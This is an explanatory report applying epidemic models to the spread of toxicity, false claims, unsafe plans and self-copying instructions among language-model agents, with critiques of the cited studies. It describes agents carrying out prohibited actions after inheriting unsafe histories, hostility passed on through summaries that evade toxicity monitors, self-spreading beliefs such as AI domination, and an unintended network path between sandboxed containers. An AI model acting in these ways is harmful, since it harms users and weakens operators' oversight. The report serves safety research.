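# Epidemic Models of Toxic and Harmful Content Spreading Between Language-Model Agents

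## How can harmful content spread between AI agents like a disease?

An agent is a language model that reads messages or files, may keep a memory, and writes or acts in response. Companies and researchers increasingly run agents in groups, where one agent can read what another writes. If the first agent writes something abusive, false or dangerous, the second may produce harmful text too, which a third may then read. Epidemic models describe such chains mathematically. Researchers borrowed them from the study of infectious disease, where they relate the chance that a single contact passes on an infection to the number of people who eventually catch it.

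Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, built a small chain of this sort. They took posts from Reddit's politics forum and had agents running OpenAI's GPT-4o mini write a thread of replies under each one. The first agent to reply was told to be hostile in one run and constructive in the other. This was the only difference between the two runs, and the later agents were told both times to act as engaged users. The researchers then scored every later reply with Detoxify, an open-source classifier that rates text from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). Across 200 pairs of runs in which each reply followed the last in a single line, the later agents averaged 0.27 after a hostile opener and less than 0.001 after a constructive one. Many of the replies after a hostile opener were still civil, which pulled the average down, but the most toxic 5% scored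 0.93 or higher.

### Agents, context and the communication graph

The model did not change during that experiment. What a language model writes depends on its weights, which are the numbers set during training, and on its context, which is the text it is given at that moment. An agent's context holds its instructions, the messages it has received, the files it has opened and the results of any tools it has used. Memory is text that the system stores to put back into the context later. In some of Wang and colleagues' runs, the memory was a running summary of under 80 words, which the same model rewrote after each turn. A hostile message can therefore keep affecting an agent after the original has left its context, through whatever remains of it in the summary.

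An agent is "infected" if its output carries the harmful content, as judged by whatever test a given study uses. Because the infection is held in text, wiping the agent's context and memory removes it, which is a cure that medicine does not have. The agent is then just as easy to infect as before.

An agent can infect the agents that read its output. Researchers represent this as a communication graph, in which each agent is a node and a link runs from one agent to another if the first one's output enters the second one's context. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, reconstruct the graph from message-routing logs and write it as a matrix A, with a 1 in row i and column j whenever agent i reads agent j. The links have a direction, so an agent that reads every other agent's reports but sends nothing back can be infected by any of them but can't infect them. In a fully connected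 network every agent reads every other, while in a sparse one each agent reads only a few.

The designers' intended graph may also omit links. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) examined public software for testing agents, where each agent gets its own task and has no reason to hear from the others. One tool, mini-SWE-agent, is a coding agent that can run each task in its own Docker container, a walled-off software environment. The team started two containers with the default settings and found that they shared a network. They set up a small file service in one container and read three newly created markers from the other, until they switched off the reading container's networking. They supplied the address by hand and used no language model, so the test showed that the path exists, but not whether an agent would find and use it. Such a path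 counts as a link only once something travels along it into the receiving agent's context.

### The SIR model and its relatives

*Epidemic processes in complex networks* (Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues, 2014) traces the mathematical modelling of epidemics to Daniel Bernoulli in 1760 and its modern form to Kermack and McKendrick in 1927. The best-known model, SIR, divides a population of N into three groups. Susceptible (S) individuals do not carry the infection but can catch it, infected (I) individuals carry it and can pass it on, and recovered (R) individuals no longer carry it and cannot catch it again.

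In the simplest setting everyone mixes at random, so that any agent is as likely to meet one agent as another. Suppose each infected agent contacts c others per round, and each contact with a susceptible agent succeeds with probability p, the transmission probability. The product c × p is the transmission rate, β. Only a fraction S/N of the contacts reach agents that are still susceptible, since the others land on agents that already have the content or have had it. Meanwhile each infected agent recovers with probability γ per round, whether because someone corrects it, because the content falls out of its memory, or because an operator resets it. From one round to the next:

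S(t+1) = S(t) − β S(t) I(t) / N

I(t+1) = I(t) + β S(t) I(t) / N − γ I(t)

Everyone outside these two groups has recovered. Textbooks usually write the same model in continuous time, as dS/dt = −βSI/N and dI/dt = βSI/N − γI.

Two variants need only small changes. In the SIS model, recovery gives no protection, so the γI agents that recover become susceptible again. That would suit an agent that forgets a false claim and can then accept it again when it reappears. In the SI model, γ is zero and no agent recovers, which might describe content in a permanent memory that no one cleans.

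Early in an outbreak nearly everyone is susceptible, S/N is close to 1, and the number infected multiplies by about 1 + β − γ each round. It grows if β is larger than γ. There is another way to put this. An infected agent stays infected for 1/γ rounds on average and infects β others in each of them, so over its whole infectious life it infects

R0 = β / γ

others. This is the reproduction number. Above 1 the content spreads, and below 1 it fades out after a few infections. The calculation supposes that everyone else is susceptible. Later on, as fewer such agents remain, the same count (then written simply R) drops.

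### A population of 1,000 agents

Suppose 1,000 agents mix at random. Each infected agent contacts 4 others per round, 10% of contacts with susceptible agents succeed, and 20% of infected agents recover each round. The transmission rate is then β = 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, the recovery rate is γ = 0.2, and R0 = β/γ = 2.

If 10 agents are infected at the start, they make 40 contacts in the first round. Averaged over many runs, 39.6 of those contacts reach susceptible agents, and a tenth of those succeed, causing 3.96 new infections. Two of the original ten agents recover, which leaves 11.96 infected. The next rounds work the same way.

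| After round | Susceptible | Infected | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 986.0 | 12.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 981.3 | 14.3 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 975.7 | 17.0 | 7.2 |
| 4 | 969.1 | 20.3 | 10.7 |
| 5 | 961.2 | 24.1 | 14.7 |

Growth of just under 20% a round compounds, and the infected count peaks in round 23 at about 166 agents. The count starts to fall once the susceptible group drops below N/R0, here 500, because each infected agent then infects fewer than one other on average. For the continuous-time model, *Daily profile of COVID-19 infections in Europe* gives the peak as 1 − (1 + ln R0)/R0, or about 15% of the population when R0 is 2. The round-by-round peak is a little higher because that model moves in whole steps and starts with ten cases.

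How many agents carry the content at some point before it dies out? There is a short argument for this, which *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* sets out. Let A be the fraction of the population that ever catches the infection. Those A × N agents each make R0 successful transmissions on average, counting the ones wasted on agents that have already had it. Spread over the whole population, that is R0 × A transmissions received per agent. If they land at random, the chance of receiving none is e^(−R0·A). But the agents that receive none are exactly the ones that escape, a fraction 1 − A. Hence

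A = 1 − e^(−R0·A)

Because A can't be isolated algebraically, we find it by repeated substitution. With R0 = 2, putting A = 1 into the right-hand side gives 0.865. Putting that result back in gives 0.823, then 0.807, then 0.801, and the sequence settles at 0.797. About 80% of the agents therefore carry the content at some time, close to the 81% found by running the table to the end. The remaining fifth escape because the outbreak runs short of agents to infect and ends before reaching them, not because they have any special resistance.

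With the same numbers, the infected count under SIS rises until recoveries balance new infections. This happens when β × S/N = γ, which here means half the population is susceptible. At that point, 500 infected agents infect 100 others per round and 100 recover. Individual agents keep catching and losing the content, but the infected share stays at 50%. Under SI, all 1,000 agents end up infected.

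The first few rounds show little about which of these outcomes will follow. After five rounds, the SIR model has 24.1 infected agents and the SIS model has 24.3. The two would be hard to tell apart in a short experiment, even though the content eventually dies out in the SIR model and persists in the SIS model. The SI model is already easy to distinguish, with 52 infected agents.

These results depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that averages are a good guide, and Pastor-Satorras and colleagues caution that this holds only for large populations. When few agents are infected, an outbreak can die out by chance even with R0 above 1. With the numbers above, this happens to about 43% of outbreaks that start from a single agent, which matters for teams of agents because many have only five members. The second assumption is that agents mix at random. Agents in a real system mostly read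 the same few others repeatedly, so whether an outbreak takes off depends on which agents read which, as well as on β and γ.

### From rumours to toxic tweets

*The role of multiple repetitions on the size of a rumor* (2020) recounts that several writers remarked on the likeness between rumours and diseases in the early 1960s, and that Daley and Kendall questioned it. In Daley and Kendall's own model, ignorants have not heard the rumour, spreaders pass it on, and stiflers know it but have stopped telling it. *Unifying Markov Chain Approach for Disease and Rumor Spreading in Complex Networks* (2016) matches these one for one with the susceptible, infected and recovered groups in disease models.

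A patient recovers after a while regardless of whom they meet, but a spreader stops after meeting people who already know the rumour, presumably because it is no longer news. In Maki and Thompson's simplified version, a spreader who contacts another spreader or a stifler becomes a stifler, and the person contacted doesn't change. At the start hardly anybody knows the rumour, so spreaders rarely stop, and the rumour grows even if each telling is unlikely to catch on. Unlike the SIR model, this model has no reproduction number that must exceed 1 for the rumour to spread. Yet if every contact takes effect, the share of people who eventually hear the rumour satisfies the same equation as in the worked example, A = 1 − e^(−2A), and is again about 80%.

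Researchers later applied these tools to toxicity among human users of social media. In *Developing an Epidemiological Model to Study Spread of Toxicity on YouTube*, Obadimu, Mead and colleagues (2020) proposed the STRS model, an SIR model with temporary immunity, in which users go from susceptible to toxic to recovered and then back to susceptible. In *Applying an Epidemiological Model to Evaluate the Propagation of Toxicity*, Maleki, Arani and colleagues (2022) described the earlier paper as a theoretical exercise without real data and presented a model they could fit to Twitter data.

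Their model, SEIZ, adds two groups to the susceptible and the infected. Exposed users (E) have seen the content and may post it after a delay, while skeptics (Z) have seen it and decided not to. A susceptible user who meets an infected one either starts posting at once or becomes exposed. One who meets a skeptic becomes either a skeptic or, counterintuitively, exposed. Exposed users later become infected, either on their own or after further contact. Unlike SIR, SEIZ accounts for people who see an insult and scroll past it. But infected users never leave the infected group, so this SEIZ model resembles SI with hesitation and refusal added.

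Maleki and colleagues fitted the SEIZ model to tweets from 2020 with hashtags that joined an expletive to masks, vaccines, lockdowns or Covid. They reported errors between 0.05 and 0.11 for the four sets and concluded that SEIZ models the spread of toxicity well. That conclusion seems too strong. A user counted as infected on posting the hashtag, so one of their examples is a person swearing at the virus out of shame that America had failed to contain it. The model also has six adjustable parameters to match one rising curve per hashtag, and thousands of people reacting separately to the same news could just as well produce such a curve. A good fit therefore shows that contagion could have caused the rise, but not that users caught toxicity from one another.

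The same worry applies to later refinements. *A Comparative Study of Toxicity Propagation Using Epidemiological Models* (Yousefi, 2024) compared five models on five datasets. The model that splits infected users into moderately and highly toxic had the lowest errors on all five. The split is sensible, since a sneer is much less severe than a death threat, but it also gives the model more freedom to fit the data.

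Vaidya, Bhagat and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling the Spread of Toxicity and Exploring its Mitigation*, studied individual users instead of totals. They compared the toxicity of each user's posts with that of the posts the user received on Twitter, Koo (an Indian platform) and Gab. Some users sent out more toxicity than they received, some less, and most about the same. Nearly half stayed in one of these categories over time, and the others moved between them in no fixed order. The researchers took this as a sign that SIR-like models may have limited effectiveness for toxicity. The finding is a real difficulty for such models but a somewhat indirect test of them, because amplifying toxicity is not the same as being infected, and the two should not be expected to follow the same sequence.

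In *Simulating Toxicity Diffusion with Moderation-Aware SEIZ Models*, Pollacci, Milli and colleagues use disease vocabulary to describe exposure, activation and resistance in a network, but deny any equivalence with biological contagion. *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026) criticizes SIR and SIS models for reducing the content, the reader's profile and the surrounding community to a single transmission probability.

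### Four kinds of harmful content

That complaint is strongest when the type of content varies. "Harmful content" between agents covers at least toxic language, false claims, unsafe plans and instructions that copy themselves, and there is no reason to expect the same p and γ to fit them all. Even what counts as an infected agent differs for each type.

Detoxify scores toxicity from 0 to 1, but an epidemic model has to count each agent as infected or not, so researchers must choose a cutoff. Wang and colleagues use 0.5. An agent that answers abuse with a reply scoring 0.4 therefore counts as healthy, although its reply might still make the next agent's more toxic. Unlike a virus, toxic language can become milder or harsher with each reply.

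False claims are hard to track because repeating a claim is different from believing it. Xie and colleagues follow a single false statement, such as that a program depends on a particular version of a software library. They count an agent as having adopted the statement if its output implies it or its conclusion relies on it, but not if the agent quotes it only to reject it. Searching for the statement's wording would therefore count some healthy agents as infected and miss some infected ones. Unlike insults, false claims also have a kind of cure, because an agent can look up the facts.

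Instructions that copy themselves are the closest thing to a virus because they include a command to pass them on. Even with these instructions, *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) found that a few agents did most of the spreading, which an average like R0 does not show.

Unsafe plans require an agent to act as well as write. Wu and colleagues tested whether such plans carry over between agents, using 20 scenarios in which an agent had a chance to do something its rules prohibited. A version of the Qwen-27B model with weakened refusals worked on each task and stopped just before the prohibited action. The next agent received that history as if it were its own work and was told only to continue. The four model set-ups in the main comparison took the prohibited action 0–5% of the time on ordinary tasks and 40–95% of the time after inheriting the unsafe history. These rates were also 5 to 45 percentage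 points higher than when the agent received an outright malicious request for the same action. Each scenario ran once per condition, so 5% is a single failure and the exact figures are imprecise, but the difference between ordinary tasks and inherited histories is too large for this to explain.

Those percentages can be used as transmission probabilities in an epidemic model only if each agent that takes up the plan passes it on in a form as persuasive as the one it received. Wu and colleagues measured one hand-off, from a history they had written for the purpose, so their results don't show whether this holds. If it does, and an infected agent hands its work to d others before someone stops it, each of which takes up the plan with probability q, then R0 = d × q. At q = 0.4 the plan would spread once d passed 2.5, and at q = 0.95 two successors per agent would be enough.

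## Does toxic language pass from one agent to the next?

Toxic language passes between agents, at least over a few replies. The best evidence is the Reddit experiment by Wang and colleagues, where one hostile agent made the others more toxic although nobody had told them to be hostile. Whether the toxicity lasts depends on how much of the earlier conversation the agents can read and what they are asked to do with it.

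### The effect of one hostile reply

Wang and colleagues ran each thread twice, once with a hostile first responder and once with a constructive one. They kept the order of replies the same in both runs, as well as the random seed that the model uses to pick its words. They excluded opening posts that scored above 0.5 for toxicity, so that the first responder was the only openly toxic source. They then averaged the toxicity of all the other agents' replies in each run and subtracted the constructive average from the hostile one. In chains of four messages where every agent could read the whole thread, the hostile average was 0.268 higher, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.207 to 0.279.

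This is strong evidence of causation, because the later agents hardly ever became toxic after a constructive opener. The effect extends beyond GPT-4o mini, since agents running Meta's Llama 3.1 8B showed a rise of 0.130 in chains that also had a memory.

The average rise doesn't tell us how many replies crossed the toxicity cutoff, which we need for an epidemic model's transmission probability. A mean of 0.27 could come from a quarter of the replies being extremely toxic or from every reply being somewhat rude. At least 5% of the replies scored above the cutoff of 0.5, because the top 5% scored 0.93 or more. If more than about half had scored above 0.5, the mean would be higher than 0.27. If each reader of a toxic message had a chance of becoming toxic between these two bounds, an agent with three readers would infect between 0.15 and 1.5 others on average. The toxicity would die out at the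 low end of that range and spread at the high end.

### Transcripts and summaries

Toxicity can reach a later agent through the raw transcript or a summary of it. Wang and colleagues separated these routes by changing what later agents in the chain could read.

| What later agents read | Average rise in toxicity | Toxicity of the last reply |
|---|---|---|
| Whole thread | 0.268 | 0.143 |
| Previous message only | 0.166 | 0.017 |
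| Summary and previous message | 0.168 | 0.147 |
| Summary only | 0.012 | 0.033 |

Only the second row, where each agent reads just the previous message, tests whether toxicity passes from agent to agent through the messages alone. In that setup, the toxicity had almost disappeared by the last reply. When agents read the whole thread, each one reads the hostile opener directly, so the communication graph links the opener to every later agent even though the replies form a line.

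Adding a summary to the previous message left the average rise nearly unchanged, but it made the last reply more than eight times as toxic. The summary seems to have kept the conflict going after the agents could no longer see the original insult. In an epidemic model, this means that memory either lowers the recovery probability γ or repeatedly exposes the same agents, but these measurements don't show which.

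What makes this route awkward to monitor is that the summaries did not look toxic. After a hostile opener they averaged 0.085 on Detoxify, and every one scored below the usual cutoff of 0.5. A summary might report that a discussion has become heated, for instance, which is polite and perhaps accurate, and still lead the next agent to join the fight. Wang and colleagues call this memory laundering. They measure it with the sub-threshold propagation gap, which for a cutoff τ is

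gap(τ) = (average toxicity of the next reply in hostile runs, where the summary scored below τ) − (the same average in constructive runs)

With τ = 0.5, the next reply's toxicity averaged 0.141 in the hostile runs and 0.001 in the constructive ones. A monitor that checked only the summaries would have passed all of them.

The 0.140 gap overstates the effect of the summaries because the agents in that comparison also read the previous message, which could be openly toxic. When they read only the summary, the gap was 0.097. Even this is hard to reconcile with the average rise of 0.012 in the same condition. The two numbers should be close, because every summary counted as clean and restricting the comparison to clean summaries excludes nothing. The claim that at least 99% of summaries stayed clean at any cutoff down to 0.03 also conflicts with the hostile-run summaries' average of 0.085. If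 99% scored below 0.03 and the rest below 0.5, the average could be at most about 0.035.

The existence of the effect is better established than its size. Removing hostile messages before the model summarised them brought the gap close to zero, as expected if the summaries had been picking up something from those messages. On Llama the gap was only 0.015, with a standard error of 0.008, so its size may depend heavily on the model. The spread of emotional tone also varies by model. In the crowd simulation in *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026), alarm spread from agent to agent, but one model did not sustain it.

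If the effect is real, the usual test for infection misses some carriers, much as checking for symptoms misses asymptomatic patients. An agent whose last message is clean but whose summary is contaminated counts as susceptible or recovered, yet its next reply may be toxic. The data would then show new infections with no visible source, and a model fitted to them would overestimate how quickly agents recover.

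Hostility can also affect an agent without making it toxic. In *Beyond Inefficiency*, Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold (2026) had pairs of agents debate until one convinced the other, and made one agent toxic in some debates. At the highest toxicity tested for each model, debates took about 25% more turns with Llama 3.1 405B, 74% more with GPT-OSS 120B and 143% more with Mistral 24B. They did not test whether the other agent became toxic, and an infection test based on toxic wording would not detect the delay.

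### Chains and branching threads

Most discussions branch, because a message can receive several replies. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with trees in which each message received three replies, trees with extra links between the branches, and shallower trees in which each message received five replies. The hostile agent replied once in some runs and several times in others. The table gives the average rise in the other agents' toxicity.

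| Shape of the thread | One hostile reply | Several hostile replies |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.268 | not reported |
| Tree, three replies each | 0.107 | 0.225 |
| Tree with cross-links | 0.034 | 0.155 |
| High branching, five replies each | 0.025 | 0.060 |

All the increases were statistically significant. Each agent in a chain reads little, so one hostile message makes up a large share of what it reads. In a branching thread, the same message is one among many civil ones. Summaries also had a hidden influence in branching threads, with a sub-threshold gap of 0.049 in trees. The order of the three branching shapes is less certain than it appears in the table. For a single hostile reply, the interval for the plain tree (0.013 to 0.220) overlaps with the interval for high branching (0.006 to 0.106).

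Branching doesn't necessarily make an outbreak smaller, because these figures are averages per reply and a tree has many more replies. The chain has three messages after the opener, so its total extra toxicity is about 3 × 0.268 = 0.8. A tree with three levels below its root and three replies to each message has 40 messages, and its total is 39 × 0.107, or about 4. By the same calculation, the high-branching thread, with 31 messages, has a total of about 0.75, close to the chain's. The reproduction number can therefore be high even when the chance per reader is low, if there are enough readers.

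### A correlation between parents and replies

Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti (2026), in *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations*, studied something closer to a whole social network. They gave 30 agents personalities and demographic profiles drawn from survey and Reddit data, then let them post and comment for 50 rounds on topics including abortion and climate change. The agents ran an uncensored version of the SOLAR-10B model. Google's Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, scored every message. Across five simulations, a comment's toxicity had a rank correlation of 0.39 with the toxicity of the message it answered, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two always rise together.

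Fidone and colleagues take this as proof that the agents influence one another, but it is weaker evidence than Wang and colleagues' paired runs, because a parent message and its reply can both be toxic for a shared reason. Every commenting agent also saw the thread's main post, so an inflammatory post about abortion could have provoked two agents separately. A common explanation for human users, that they may seek out hostile threads, does not apply here because these agents chose which messages to answer by how recent they were.

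The prompt is a bigger problem. The researchers tried three versions and kept the one that produced toxicity levels closest to those of real Reddit comments. That version instructed agents to calibrate their use of toxic language to the information they received, so some of the correlation may come from agents following the instruction. We can learn little from that part about agents without it.

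In another simulation, which comes closer to an intervention, Fidone and colleagues grouped the five most toxic agents with the least toxic one for 250 rounds. The agents, including the least toxic one, became markedly more toxic than they had been in the full population. A shared topic can't easily explain why the same agents behaved differently in different company. But this was a single run with six agents, and it lasted five times as long as the other simulations.

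Human conversations show the same association. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, analysed 1.25 million crowd-rated comments from news sites. A reply to a toxic comment was 2.39 times as likely to be toxic as a reply to a non-toxic one. When they used one rater's opinion per comment instead of the majority's, the ratio for the same comments fell to 1.63. Random disagreement between raters weakens the measured association, so the strength of the apparent contagion depends partly on who labels the comments.

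Automatic classifiers can overstate or understate contagion. Of the 14 classifier settings that Yue and Vance tested, 12 found more contagion than the human labels did. They could not test Perspective, which no longer accepts new users and closes at the end of 2026, so they used Detoxify instead. Language models, the likely successors, are especially prone to flagging comments that contain the word "you". Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments that did not contain the word and 51% of those that used it four times or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Deep replies address other people more often, so Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of a thread, while the human labels showed it falling by 0.12.

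Measuring how toxicity changes over successive agents could lead to the same error, because those agents are also replying to one another. Paired runs reduce this risk, since the civil thread contains replies at the same depths, but some risk remains because an agent may well say "you" more often when it answers an insult.

### Fading over several hops

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) found that toxicity quickly fell to nearly zero as text passed along a chain of agents, whatever its starting level. The first agent received a text written by a human, and each later agent received the previous agent's version, for 50 steps. Depending on the task, agents had to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. The researchers ran five chains for each combination of six models, three tasks and 20 starting texts.

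To compare toxicity with other properties of the texts, Perez and colleagues fitted a line relating the value at the end of a chain to the value at the start:

final value = a + s × initial value

Suppose a chain of agents turns a starting value x, such as a toxicity score, into a + sx. Differences between starting texts remain in full when s is 1 and disappear when s is 0. For values of s between these, repeatedly feeding the end of one chain into another moves the value towards a/(1 − s), called an attractor, and 1 − s measures how strongly it pulls. If a is 0.01 and s is 0.1, a text with a toxicity of 0.9 would come out of the first chain at 0.10 and the second at 0.02, approaching 0.011. In the experiment, the pull was significantly stronger for toxicity than for positivity, difficulty or length.

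Both this study and the one by Wang and colleagues scored toxicity with Detoxify and used GPT-4o mini, so neither the classifier nor the choice of model alone explains their different results. The tasks differed. An agent asked to rewrite an insult can tone it down, while an agent playing an engaged user on a politics forum has a reason to answer the insult back. The agents also read different things. In the telephone game, each agent saw only the previous version, as did agents in the Reddit chains where toxicity had nearly vanished by the last reply. The two studies therefore agree fairly well on what happens when agents can't see the original message.

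Perez and colleagues scored the texts but did not test how a new agent would respond to them, and the work on summaries shows that a text with a toxicity score near zero can still convey hostility. If any hidden hostility survived the paraphrasing, though, it did not make the texts toxic again over the rest of the 50 steps. The models, which date from 2023 and 2024, reduced toxicity at different rates. When the task was to take inspiration from the text, Mistral 7B's texts were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one step, but Llama's were much less toxic after nine. A transmission probability measured over one step could therefore rank the two models in the wrong order for longer chains.

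Standard epidemic models use the same p for the second and the tenth generation of infections. In the previous section, an outbreak with R0 = 2 reached about 80% of 1,000 agents. If infectiousness halved with every hop, the first agent would still infect two others, but each of those would infect only one, and the next two would infect half an agent each on average. The successive generations would be 2, 2, 1, 0.25 and so on, which add up to about 5.3. The outbreak would stop after about five further infections, however many agents there were. The halving is only an illustration, but any steady loss of strength eventually brings the number infected by each agent below 1.

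### Amplifiers, copycats and attenuators

Agents need not weaken what they receive. They may also strengthen it, and Vaidya and colleagues built this into their model of human users. For each user they calculated a shift, which is the average toxicity of the user's own posts minus that of the accounts the user received posts from. On Twitter, 5.3% of users were amplifiers with unusually large positive shifts, 1.4% were attenuators with unusually large negative ones, and the remaining 93.3% were copycats. In their model, what a user sends out is

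output toxicity = average input toxicity + shift

where the shift depends on the user's category and, on Twitter and Koo, also on how toxic the input is. The total amount of toxicity in the network can then grow or shrink as messages move through it.

The share of copycats is large partly because the researchers counted only statistical outliers as amplifiers or attenuators, which left most users as copycats. A copycat's shift could range from −0.2 to 0.2 on Twitter and from −0.4 to 0.3 on Gab, so a Gab user who received an average toxicity of 0.5 and sent out 0.2 could still count as copying. Even a small shift doesn't prove copying, because people who follow one another often talk about the same subjects in the same tone.

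The paraphrasing agents attenuated toxicity, but *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues, 2025) produced agents that amplified it. In that study, six models impersonated 1,186 users of X (formerly Twitter) and replied to posts about the 2024 US election. Models given only the user's political leaning wrote few toxic replies. When also given the user's profile and 30 of their earlier posts, most models tended to write replies more toxic than the user's typical post. Google's models exceeded the human rate of about 5% toxic replies.

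This shows that an agent can amplify toxic text in its context, but not that agents catch toxicity from one another. The prompt presented those 30 posts as the agent's own and told it to reply in character, so it was in effect imitating itself. Each exchange also ended after a single reply. The result is most relevant to agents with a long memory of their own posts, because an agent that exaggerates its past style and then stores what it writes could become more toxic without any further exposure. An SIR model cannot represent this, because it assumes that every infection comes from another agent.

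Any fixed cutoff can also hide transmission when agents reply with more or less toxicity than they received. Suppose one agent writes a message scoring 0.9, a second replies at 0.45, and a third answers that reply at 0.7. With a cutoff of 0.5, an epidemic model records the first agent as infected, the second as healthy, and the third as a new infection with no apparent source. Lowering the cutoff to 0.4 would restore the chain but also count more merely irritable replies as infections. A model that tracks the scores themselves needs no cutoff, but it requires an estimate of how each agent responds to every level of toxicity, whereas SIR requires only a single p.

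## What counts as infection and recovery in an agent?

There is no standard test for whether an agent is infected. Depending on the study, an agent may count as infected if it repeats an exact string, relies on a false claim, writes something that scores above a toxicity cutoff or carries out a prohibited action. The choice of test can change the measured infection rate by half or more, even if the agents behave identically. Definitions of recovery vary just as much, yet a model may use the same recovery rate, γ, for correction, forgetting and resets.

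### What researchers look for

A meaningless string is the easiest content to detect. To calibrate their model, Xie and colleagues gave one agent a random codeword and counted other agents as infected once their output contained an exact copy. An agent that changed one capital letter counted as healthy. This strictness hardly matters for a codeword, and for false claims they use the test of meaning described earlier.

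Other researchers look at what an agent stores. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, tracked beliefs that come with an instruction to spread them, such as a deep love of whales or a conviction that AI should dominate humans. In one experiment, six agents shared a coding project and each kept a memory file. At the end, a language model rated how far each file promoted the belief, from 0 to 3, and only agents with a 3 counted as infected. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, used a much simpler test: they asked agents questions with two possible answers and counted an agent as infected if it gave the planted false answer.

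| Study | Content | An agent counts as infected if |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, calibration | Random codeword | its output contains the exact codeword |
| Xie and colleagues, false claims | False claim | its output implies the claim or relies on it |
| Niu and colleagues | False claim | it gives the false answer |
| Wang and colleagues | Toxic language | its reply scores above 0.5 |
| Wu and colleagues | Unsafe plan | it carries out the prohibited action |
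| Papadopoulos and colleagues | Self-spreading belief | its memory file clearly promotes the belief |

Each of these tests can miss infected agents. In the experiment on AI welfare, for example, DeepSeek V3.2 wrote nothing to its memory file, apparently because it wasn't capable enough, so its infection rate of zero doesn't show that it resisted the belief. Papadopoulos and colleagues also tried judging the whole transcript and questioning the agents afterwards, but found those methods noisy.

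An executed action is hard to dispute, and it is the outcome operators most want to prevent. But a test based on executed actions would record an agent as healthy if it passed an unsafe plan to another agent without acting on it. This error matters in an epidemic model because the model depends on who passes the content on.

### How the test changes the count

The experiment by Niu and colleagues shows the effect most clearly because their agents behaved so regularly. Six agents running xAI's Grok 4.3 each had a private source with a stated reliability between 0.74 and 0.90. When a neighbour sent one of them the false answer, that report had a stated reliability of 0.80. In all 420 decisions, the agents chose the answer with the higher stated reliability, or answered "unsure" when the two were equal. Two of the six private sources were below 0.80 and one was exactly 0.80, so a third of the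 agents first exposed adopted the false answer, a sixth were unsure and half kept the correct one.

The researchers treated unsure agents as exposed but not infected, which gives an infection rate of 33%. Counting every agent that gave up the right answer as infected would give 50% from the same transcripts. The researchers in effect set the rate when they chose the reliabilities, so neither figure measures how easily Grok accepts falsehoods in general.

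Whether an agent counts as infected can also change over time. *Agent Smith* (2024) describes a simulation in which 256 agents chat in pairs and exchange images, one of which makes agents produce harmful text. An agent counts as infected only if it both carries that image and shows symptoms. After eight rounds, 23% of the agents had been infected at some point, but only 14% were infected in that round. The other 9% presumably still carried the image but happened to behave normally, so they could infect others later. They are unlikely to have lost the image, because each agent stores up to ten images and eight rounds are too few to push one out.

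A count of agents that have ever been infected can only rise, so it can make a stable population look like an epidemic. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) examined Chirper.ai, a social network for AI agents, and labelled an agent toxic if it had ever shared a post with a toxicity score above 0.5. This gave 9,813 toxic agents out of about 32,000, or 31%. Suppose each post an agent writes has a 1% chance of being toxic, regardless of what the agent reads. After 100 posts, the chance that the agent has been labelled toxic is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. The study used the label to identify which agents post toxic content, and it is reasonable for that purpose. But even without contagion, the number of agents labelled toxic would rise over time, like the infected count in an SI model.

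Studies also differ in their toxicity cutoffs. Nudo and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.6, but on a different classifier from Wang and colleagues. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of people's conversations with chatbots, uses the same classifier as Wang and colleagues with a cutoff of 0.1. A reply scoring 0.3 would count as toxic in *ShareChat* but civil in the Reddit experiment.

Infection is hardest to define when the content changes as it spreads. Papadopoulos and colleagues also passed their beliefs along chains of up to ten hops, where each newly infected agent met agents that had not yet seen the content. They counted an agent as infected if its files contained something it was likely to pass on, even if this was no longer the original belief, and used separate questions to test for the belief itself. In some chains the infection rate held steady while the belief faded away. One message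 began as a case for American dominance and ended as a remark about the computer systems that the agents ran on. The epidemic was successful as measured by transmission, even though the original belief had died out. An operator worried about nationalist agents would care about the belief, while one worried about agents wasting their time on chain letters might care only about transmission.

The test for infection also affects the fitted parameters. In a star-shaped network, where every agent communicates through a central one, Xie and colleagues estimated a transmission probability p of 0.67 for the codeword. For false claims planted in realistic tasks, they estimated 0.47 in one star-shaped system and 0.22 in another. The tasks and software also differed, so the test is only part of the explanation. Still, a p measured with a codeword shouldn't be used for false claims.

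### One false claim in four states

So far an agent has been either infected or not, but Niu and colleagues use four states to follow a single checkable false claim. A susceptible agent has neither the claim nor a correction in its current messages. An exposed agent has received the claim but has not repeated or used it. An infectious agent asserts the claim, uses it or passes it on as true. A corrected agent has explicitly rejected the claim and still has the evidence against it. The model is called SEICS after the initials of these states, with the final S for a return to the susceptible state.

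All four states can be read from message logs, so nobody has to decide what a language model believes. An agent can change state in six ways:

| Change | What happens | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible to exposed | The agent receives the claim | λ |
| Exposed to infectious | It adopts the claim | σ |
| Exposed to corrected | It rejects the claim before passing it on | r |
| Infectious to corrected | It rejects the claim after spreading it | γ |
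| Corrected to susceptible | It loses the correction | ω |
| Susceptible to corrected | It checks the facts in advance | v |

Suppose a planning agent wrongly writes that a software library has been discontinued. A programming agent reads this and becomes exposed. If it looks up the library and replies that the planner is wrong, it becomes corrected without misleading anyone. If it writes its code around the false claim, it becomes infectious. A failed test may later make it reject the claim, but by then a reviewing agent may have read the code. The programmer can end up corrected either way, and only the order of the messages shows whether it exposed another agent first. If the test result later drops out of the programmer's context, the programmer becomes susceptible again.

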